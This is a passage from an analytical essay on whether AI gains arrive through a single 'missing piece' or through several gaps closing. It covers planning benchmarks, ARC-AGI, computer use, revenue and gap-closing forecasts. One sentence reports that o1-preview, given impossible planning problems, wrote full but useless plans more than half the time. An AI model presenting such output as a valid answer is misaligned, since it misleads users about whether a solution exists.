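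The models achieved this by training on more text and then on similar sentences. Little else changed at the time. In 2020, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about somebody who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. Davis had helped Levesque develop the schemas, and he and Marcus later co-wrote a review with others, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that machines had passed the test but not that machines had common sense. Newer models rarely make such crude mistakes, but no single release stands out as having fixed them.

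### Planning

Planning is one of the usual candidates for the missing piece, and its record is the best documented. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) was designed to test whether language models can plan or only recall plans they have read. In its main task, Blocksworld, a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange blocks into given stacks. A conventional planning program works equally well whatever the blocks and moves are called, so *PlanBench* includes disguised versions of the problems that replace the usual names with misleading or random words.

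InstructGPT-3 found a valid plan for 6.8% of 600 ordinary problems, and GPT-4 for 34.3%. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the benchmark, and his colleagues then argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves. They proposed having the model suggest plans and a separate program check them. Such a combination reached 82% on some of the Blocksworld problems before any language model could do as well alone.

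In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first thinking model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within about a week. The preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, up from 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the disguised ones, where no earlier model had reached 5%. But it solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and when the researchers gave it impossible problems, it wrote a full but useless plan more than half the time. It also cost \$42 per 100 problems, while none of the older models they priced cost more than \$2.

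*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on much harder problems, including some with hundreds of blocks. The table gives the number solved out of 360.

| System | Released | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 161 | 142 |
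| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 2023 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 came out after DeepSeek-R1 but solved only about an eighth as many ordinary problems. Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-3.5 is a thinking model. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training on problems that require reasoning. Progress among the thinking models was fairly steady. So it seems that a new kind of training produced a weak ability to plan, which developers then improved.

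Familiarity may explain some of the success. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, even under random names. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

The ability also still varies between models, or at least between tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two recent models on four kinds of PlanBench problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 97% of each kind, but GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77%, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect the settings more than its ability. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems for a conventional planning program, the combination solved 90% to 100%.

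Planning of this sort had little commercial value when it arrived, because conventional software could already do it. One such program solved all 600 Blocksworld problems, in about a quarter of a second each and at almost no cost. The fourth premise of the missing-piece argument, that nothing substitutes for the missing skill, was false here. It might be true of planning an audit or an office move, where nobody has listed the permitted actions in advance, but PlanBench doesn't test that.

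### Step-by-step reasoning

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in December 2019 that neural networks were good at quick, intuitive judgements but lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. There was no agreed test for such reasoning. A crude version of it appeared in 2022, when Google researchers put step-by-step worked examples in the prompt. This raised one large model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write long chains of reasoning without such examples in the prompt.

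The improvement was broad enough to show up in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The best score rose only 4.2 points in the 15 months to June 2024, when it stood at 130.0. It then reached 135.9 with the preview of o1 in September and 142.7 with the full o1 in December. At the earlier rate, that 12.7-point rise would have taken almost four years.

Four years is well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for, and the gain came in two releases. The four-year figure also depends on the choice of trend. The slow 15 months began with GPT-4, which was probably a large advance itself, so the old rate may be misleadingly low. If the true rate was twice as high, the gain was equal to about two years of progress.

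Even so, this case comes closest to a missing piece arriving. Developers added one stage of training to models that already knew a great deal, and the models improved at planning, mathematics and puzzles at the same time. One could equally conclude that people had been treating a single weakness as several.

The effect on value was slower. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) rank the new reasoning methods alongside the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But they also cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its thinking mode, and they expect existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread.

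### Adapting to new puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and created ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice wasn't supposed to help much.

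On 5 December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described ARC-AGI as still unbeaten. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7% for a preview of o3, the successor to o1. With 172 times as much compute, the model scored 87.5%, above the prize's target of 85%.

How sudden this was depends on the comparison. The main GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and at that rate they would have needed another 57 years to match o3's score at its cheaper setting. But o1 had already scored much higher than those models, and people had also been writing programs especially for ARC. The best of these improved from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, and at that rate o3 was less than a year ahead, although o3 and the programs were scored on different sets of private puzzles. A company that wanted a general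 assistant had no use for the special programs, so the comparison with the GPT models is perhaps closer to what customers would have noticed if they had needed to solve such puzzles.

Chollet credited a new component. In his view, ordinary language models store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits a request, but cannot combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He thought o3 could do this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, and that it therefore "fixes the fundamental limitation" of earlier models. He was guessing about how o3 worked. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and even the cheaper setting cost about \$26 per puzzle, compared with roughly \$5 for a person.

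ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of its benchmark in the same format. The best model scored 3.0% in May 2025. Scores then rose in steps, including 54% for Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold in late 2025. The record was 84.6% by February 2026, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

No new component as clear as the reasoning training of 2024 explains this second rise. Chollet and colleagues point to programs and models that repeatedly revise an answer using feedback, but they also believe that developers' training data had come to resemble the test. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. After the ARC-AGI-2 record had reached 84.6%, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that these two newer models scored only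 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra has since scored highly on both tests.

### Using a computer

OSWorld, released in April 2024 as a test of everyday computer tasks, found that people completed 72% of them and the best AI system only 12%. A year later, Patel doubted Anthropic researchers' prediction that AI would use computers reliably by the end of 2026. He argued that developers had few recordings of computer use to train on, and that each practice attempt would take a long time.

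On a revised version of OSWorld, Anthropic reported 61% in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 75% in March 2026. The gains came over many releases, from better vision, better reasoning and a lot of practice in imitation websites and office programs, so no single component explains them. OpenAI now claims that Astra can handle "the most demanding professional work" on a computer. Whether that makes Patel wrong depends on what counts as reliable, since a 75% score still means failing a quarter of the tasks, and an employer would not accept that failure rate from a clerk doing routine work.

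### Anthropic's revenue

If any of these abilities made AI much more valuable, we should see that in what people pay for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose more than fivefold in about five months, from about \$9 billion at the end of 2025 to over \$47 billion in May 2026.

It's hard to attribute this to one ability because several things happened together. Anthropic's models improved at coding, long tasks and computer use over the same period, and its coding agent also improved. Firms that had spent 2025 connecting and testing agents could start using them widely. Some customers may have switched from other AI companies, which would raise Anthropic's revenue without showing that AI as a whole had become more valuable. The reasoning training of 2024, the clearest new component in this record, was already more than a year old. Isolating the effect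 of one ability would require comparing customers who had it with similar customers who didn't, while everything else stayed the same.

The rise was also less of a break from the trend than it looks. Anthropic's revenue had grown about ninefold during 2025, from roughly \$1 billion. At that pace, the next fivefold increase would have taken about nine months, so the company reached it about four months early, in May. If a missing piece arrived in early 2026, it sped up revenue growth that was already very fast.

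### Did the critics move the standard?

Critics have remained unsatisfied after machines passed their tests, and some changed what they were asking for. PlanBench originally ignored cost. After o1's preview solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that tests of such models must also consider cost, efficiency and guarantees of correctness. This was reasonable because o1 costs far more to run on some problems than on others, but conventional programs were already cheaper and more dependable before o1. They could also keep "LLMs Still Can't Plan" in their title because they classed o1 as a different kind of system.

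The accusation is less fair in other respects. The disguised problems were part of PlanBench from early on, and o1-preview failed nearly half of them. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, had said many times before o3 that passing ARC-AGI-1 wouldn't amount to general intelligence. It says the whole series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so it has to write a new test whenever AI catches up on the old one.

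The tests may instead have measured less than their designers hoped. Chollet and colleagues report that a network with only 7 million weights, which can do nothing except puzzles of this kind, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That is nine times the score of GPT-4o, which was useful to millions of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle more than general intelligence.

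In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models that solve an ARC puzzle can use its rule in other ways. A model had to write the rule as a program, recognise which new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The three strongest models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. But each of the five models in the study passed all five checks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

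Part of that drop comes from multiplying success rates. A model that passed each check 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not measure how often people pass all five checks. The results on the new puzzles are harder to dismiss, although those puzzles are probably more difficult than the old ones.

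The second reading seems right for Winograd schemas and largely right for ARC. Planning is more mixed, because the newest models do well on problems far harder than the original ones. But the second reading also makes the missing-piece argument hard to disprove. If a test was only a rough substitute for the ability, and a model passes it without a jump in usefulness, someone who believes in the missing piece can reply that the real ingredient still hasn't arrived. To rule this out, they would have to say beforehand what else should change when a system passes, for example that firms will stop employing people to check its work.

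### The ingredients people name now

Some researchers think present systems still lack something fundamental. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that a machine needs a model of the world that can predict the results of its actions. Chollet and colleagues say that AI still needs knowledge of a subject to reason about it, and that developers need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the decisive advance to be a fairly simple learning algorithm, like the one he thinks the human brain uses. He predicts that it will seem unimportant until shortly before it far surpasses people. His view is closer to a "secret sauce" argument than to a missing-piece argument, because he doesn't think language models already provide most of what is needed.

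People often infer from claims like these that advanced AI is a long way off. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes the inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came $T$ years ago, the chance that the next one is still more than $t$ years away is

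$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T + t}$$

This rule gives a 50% chance of another advance within $T$ years and a 25% chance within a third of $T$, where $T$ is the number of years since the last advance of similar importance. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so he puts a 25% chance on an equally important advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that important within about five years. By the same rule, an advance on the scale of the 2024 reasoning step would have a 25% chance of arriving within eight months.

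The rule doesn't account for what the missing idea is or how hard it might be. It also relies on landmarks that people chose in hindsight, and the next one may already exist unrecognised. Alexander thinks the estimates are if anything too long, because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast. Taken at face value, though, they leave a 75% chance that an advance as big as the transformer is more than three years away. His argument is a reason not to be confident that the wait will be long, but it doesn't justify confidence that it will be short.

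Alexander also says that a new method could reach full scale quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on building bigger systems, and AI companies now have the computers. This resembles the idea of a machine that lacks only one part, but he doesn't predict a jump. He expects companies to adopt a new method only when language models stop improving, and he expects progress then to continue from the same point at the same rate. But when thinking models arrived in 2024, progress sped up, and Epoch's index rose more than seven times as fast over the next six months as it had over the previous fifteen.

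## Do the remaining gaps close together or one at a time?

Most lists of what AI still lacks have several entries. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd mentions learning from more than about a week of experience, knowing how confident to be in a statement, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat. If there are several gaps, how suddenly AI becomes more useful depends partly on whether the gaps close together or separately.

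Suppose a system needs four more abilities before it can do a certain job alone. Each has a constant chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happens to the others, and takes four years on average. While $k$ gaps are open, any of them could be the next to close, so the expected wait is

$$\frac{4}{k}\ \text{years}$$

The expected waits are therefore 1, 1.3, 2 and 4 years, or 8.3 years in total. The table assumes that output is the product of the four qualities, and that each ability has a quality of 0.25 before it arrives and 1 afterwards.

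| Gaps still open | Output, as a share of the maximum | Expected wait until the next gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1 year |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2 years |
| 1 | 25% | 4 years |
| 0 | 100% | – |

On average, the system spends nearly half of the 8.3 years just one ability short, and then gains three quarters of its final output in one step. This is what the missing-piece argument describes, even though the last ability was no harder than the other three and only happened to take longest. People living through the last wait would probably think the remaining problem was much deeper than the ones already solved. They might also expect the wait to last for many years, although in this model the chance that it will end within the next year is always 22%.

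The last wait is this long only if the people who close one gap don't help with the others. If they all moved to the remaining gaps and were equally useful there, gaps would close at a steady one a year, and closing them all would take four years. Hughes's engineers, who concentrated on whatever was holding their system back, worked somewhat like this. But an expert on computer vision might not be much help with memory, so the actual pace is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

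Now suppose that one common cause, such as better training, improves all four abilities together, from 0.25 to 1 over two years. Output is 15% of the maximum after one year, 44% after eighteen months and 100% after two years. It still rises late and fast, as it did for the assistant that had to get ten things right in every letter, but the rise is spread over many months and no single ability is the last missing piece.

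### Ten abilities, two models

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the gaps in detail. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis of human tests. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills that anybody can check by hand. For example, a tester might show the system a person's face and ask for the person's name the next day.

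| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(These are the scores that Fourati combined in other ways, using a version that averages 58.)

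Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, but three of the largest gains had different causes. Vision improved because OpenAI added image input, hearing because it added audio input, and reasoning because it added the training that produces thinking models. Gaps can therefore close within the same two and a half years for separate reasons, and comparing two models doesn't show the order in which they closed.

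It is also unclear whether GPT-5's scores are more even than GPT-4's. The number of zeros fell from four to one, and the spread relative to the average score nearly halved. But the distance between the best and worst scores grew from eight points to ten, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The answer depends on which of these measures is used, and any of them would be a reasonable choice.

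The total is in effect an average, so it hides bottlenecks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same criticism with the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory.

The weights within each ability can make gaps even harder to see in the total score. Planning is worth one point out of 100, so a system that couldn't plan but was perfect at everything else would score 99. GPT-5 already has that point. In the sample question, the system has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights, which is much less demanding than planning an audit.

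Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, and nobody seems to have published scores for a newer one. Anyone who tried would have to decide what counts as memory. An assistant that keeps notes on past conversations could probably repeat yesterday's grocery list, one of the sample questions. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness, such as a huge context window in place of long-term memory. They think this fails for work that takes days or weeks. A strict tester might therefore still give a 2026 model zero for memory, and a lenient one might give it several points.

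### Nine ordinary problems and one hard one

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Laura Hiscott estimate how hard each gap would be to close. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close all of them except long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first thinking models.

They describe general progress as "a tide that lifts many boats". On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On a test of remembering a layout in space, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. But the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

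Several of the low scores may have the same cause, so the ten abilities may contain fewer than ten separate gaps. Models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a well-known visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that they could reason about the puzzles but had trouble seeing them. By a rough count, 11 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost were on visual tasks, which were spread across vision, reasoning and working memory.

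If Khoja and Hiscott are right, most gaps will close together and memory will close separately, which could make memory the last piece. If we change the four-gap model so that the memory gap takes ten years to close on average and the other three take two years each, memory closes last about 71% of the time. On average, the other three have all closed after 3.7 years, and all four after 10.8.

Khoja is more optimistic than that about memory. He put a 50% chance on a public model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, so a system needs more than half of them to pass 95. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But he and Hiscott also said that memory is the gap whose timing is most uncertain. Even a model that stored memories perfectly could still use them badly, as the customer-support agent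 did when it found the right refund but paid the wrong one.

### Why the gaps might stay separate

Toner expects AI to gain different abilities at quite different times. She still thinks it may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive soon.

Her reasons concern differences between tasks. Developers can train a model intensively on anything a program can mark, which is why mathematics and code have improved so fast. Arranging summer camps for three children takes no great intellect, but it is hard to write a program that marks the result. Tasks also differ in whether anyone wants the system to fail. A scientist who uses AI with her students can assume that none of them does, but a system that deals with the public or an enemy army has to withstand people who do.

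Physical work is another source of unevenness, even for some work that people can do remotely. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment and has to figure out why they don't quite work. A senior colleague could advise him by video, which counts as a purely cognitive task, but the advice draws on 40 or 50 years of tinkering in laboratories. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience giving equally good advice.

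Each of these problems needs its own remedy, such as better ways to mark open-ended work, stronger defences against manipulation, or robots. If Toner is right, the gaps will close one at a time. That still doesn't imply one large jump, because the last gap would differ from job to job. For the summer camps it might be a way to judge a good schedule, and for the chemist's adviser it might be practical experience. Each job could see a sudden gain when its last gap closed, but the total gain across many jobs would still be fairly smooth.

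Toner also describes the opposing view, that AI will lose its weaknesses once it can do AI research, because it can then work on whatever it is bad at. The record so far offers some support for this view. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that models have gained abilities that the previous generation lacked, and that nearly every finding about what AI agents can't do concerns a model that developers have since replaced. It recommends repeating such tests on each new model. It also reports that abilities remain uneven at any given time, so the record shows that gaps close, but not that they close together.

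In the four-gap model, automated research would multiply the speed of work on every gap. If it arrived when two gaps were left and made progress ten times as fast, the remaining six years would shrink to about seven months. Anyone outside the AI companies would seem to see both gaps close at once, even though the last one still took two thirds of that time.

Faster research may not speed up work on every gap equally. Developers can test a new network design in days, but they may need months to find out whether an assistant gets better at a job over that time. Automated research would probably close the gaps with quick experiments first, which could make visible progress more uneven for a while.

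### Is the unevenness shrinking?

The largest relevant study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 language models on text-based tasks from everyday office work, drawn from the O\*NET database. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without changes. In a "crashing wave", models would quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, while in a "rising tide" they would improve gradually on tasks of every kind.

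The study found a rising tide, with frontier models from 2025 outperforming those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, success rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Models produced acceptable work 60% of the time overall. At that level, making a task ten times as long lowered success by only about 7 percentage points, a much gentler decline than METR found for software tasks.

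A flat curve also makes a modest gain in success rate look like rapid growth in task length. Success at a given length rose by only 8 to 10 points a year, but because success depends so little on length, that is equivalent to doubling the task length every 2.7 months.

The study is good evidence against a single threshold that long tasks cross together, but weaker evidence about missing skills. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 select tasks on which AI was likely to save at least 10% of the time, which excluded most tasks that AI couldn't help with. The tasks were also self-contained text, so they didn't require remembering work from previous weeks. And an average can rise smoothly even if every task goes abruptly from impossible to easy, provided the tasks do so at different times. The study gave each example to only five of the 41 models, too few to show when most tasks became possible.

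Other comparisons suggest that abilities improve together but at different rates. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten companies. The correlation was 0.72, so about half of the variation was shared, and some of that probably just reflects newer models being better at everything. The two scores moved together about five times more closely at some companies than at others, and DeepSeek went from being relatively strong at science to relatively strong at coding. This suggests that a company's choices determine which gaps it closes first.

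*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a METR finding that time horizons have doubled at broadly similar rates in nine areas. Similar rates don't even out AI's abilities across areas. If horizons double every seven months in two areas, and one starts with a horizon 32 times as long, the other reaches any given level five doublings, or almost three years, later. This lag doesn't shrink, so the two areas would become useful years apart even if all the progress had a common cause. The lag would be predictable, though, unlike the random waits in the four-gap model.

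According to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), systematic measurement of jaggedness is still at an early stage. No published data series seems to track the same weaknesses across successive models, so nobody can say with much confidence whether jaggedness is shrinking.

### Adding up the gaps

One group of forecasters did estimate how many months each gap would take to close. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It was part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast starts from the point where AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of realistic but self-contained AI engineering tasks, and lists what such a system would still lack.

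The table gives their median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024, next to those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
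| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

They add the months because they define each milestone to include the previous one plus something harder. For example, an AI must be able to handle large codebases before it can reach the milestone for working on them without tests. The model then shortens the total, since better AI should speed up AI research. This speedup grows as the system improves, so a late gap takes less calendar time than an equally large early one. In the four-gap model, by contrast, the last wait is the longest.

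The forecast is much shorter if the gaps close in parallel. While developers are teaching AI to do month-long tasks, it may also be learning to work without tests, and could then pass both milestones within weeks of each other. If the gaps are also all hard or all easy together, the median time in Lifland's version falls from 42.5 months to 18, the median for the longest gap alone. In FutureSearch's version, it falls from 74.6 months to 18.3.

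But if the difficulties are unrelated, working in parallel saves much less time. Lifland's ranges are wide, from 2 to 144 months for the month-long tasks and from 0.8 to 45 months for working without tests. With seven such gaps, at least one will usually take far longer than its median, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Treating his ranges as independent lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) gives a median of roughly 42 months until the last gap closes. That is about as long as the sum of the medians, mostly because of the one slow gap.

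Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the difficulties were positively correlated and allowed for some overlap. They thought handling several projects at once would add little time because it requires largely the same skills as long tasks and large codebases. They estimated most of the gaps by judgment, with much less data than they had for time horizons and costs.

The list of gaps could be wrong. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are poor at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has passed the old ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks more clearly fell far short of what superhuman coding requires, although it accepts chess as a warning. Lifland allots only 13% of his total to unknown gaps. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that current AI lacks memory, continuous learning, judgement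 and insight, but calls all of these debatable and admits that its writer doesn't really know. If an unlisted gap is still open when the last listed one closes, the expected jump won't come.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasting methods. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats as an open question whether current methods lack something important, such as continual learning. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. That pace doesn't show whether the remaining gaps are closing together.

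### Data that would decide

The most useful data would come from running one fixed set of tests on every major release from every large developer. The tests would have to include tasks that all current models fail, since factor studies can't detect a skill that every model lacks. If a common cause dominates, most of the gaps should narrow in the same releases. If the gaps are independent, a release that greatly improves one ability should leave the others roughly unchanged.

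The order in which different companies close the gaps would also help. Four gaps can close in 24 orders. If each company closed them in a random order, the chance of three companies all following the same one would be 1 in 576. A shared order would therefore mean that some gaps are harder than others, or that companies copy each other. Publication dates could help distinguish these explanations.

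These tests would still not show how much value depends on the last gap. Researchers could measure this by taking a few hundred jobs that firms have tried and failed to give to AI, and having a person supply one missing ability at a time. For example, the person might answer only questions about past work and leave every decision to the AI. If that were enough in most jobs, memory would be a missing piece on a large scale. If a different ability were enough in each job, gains would arrive job by job. If most jobs still failed until people supplied three or four abilities, closing any single gap would change little.
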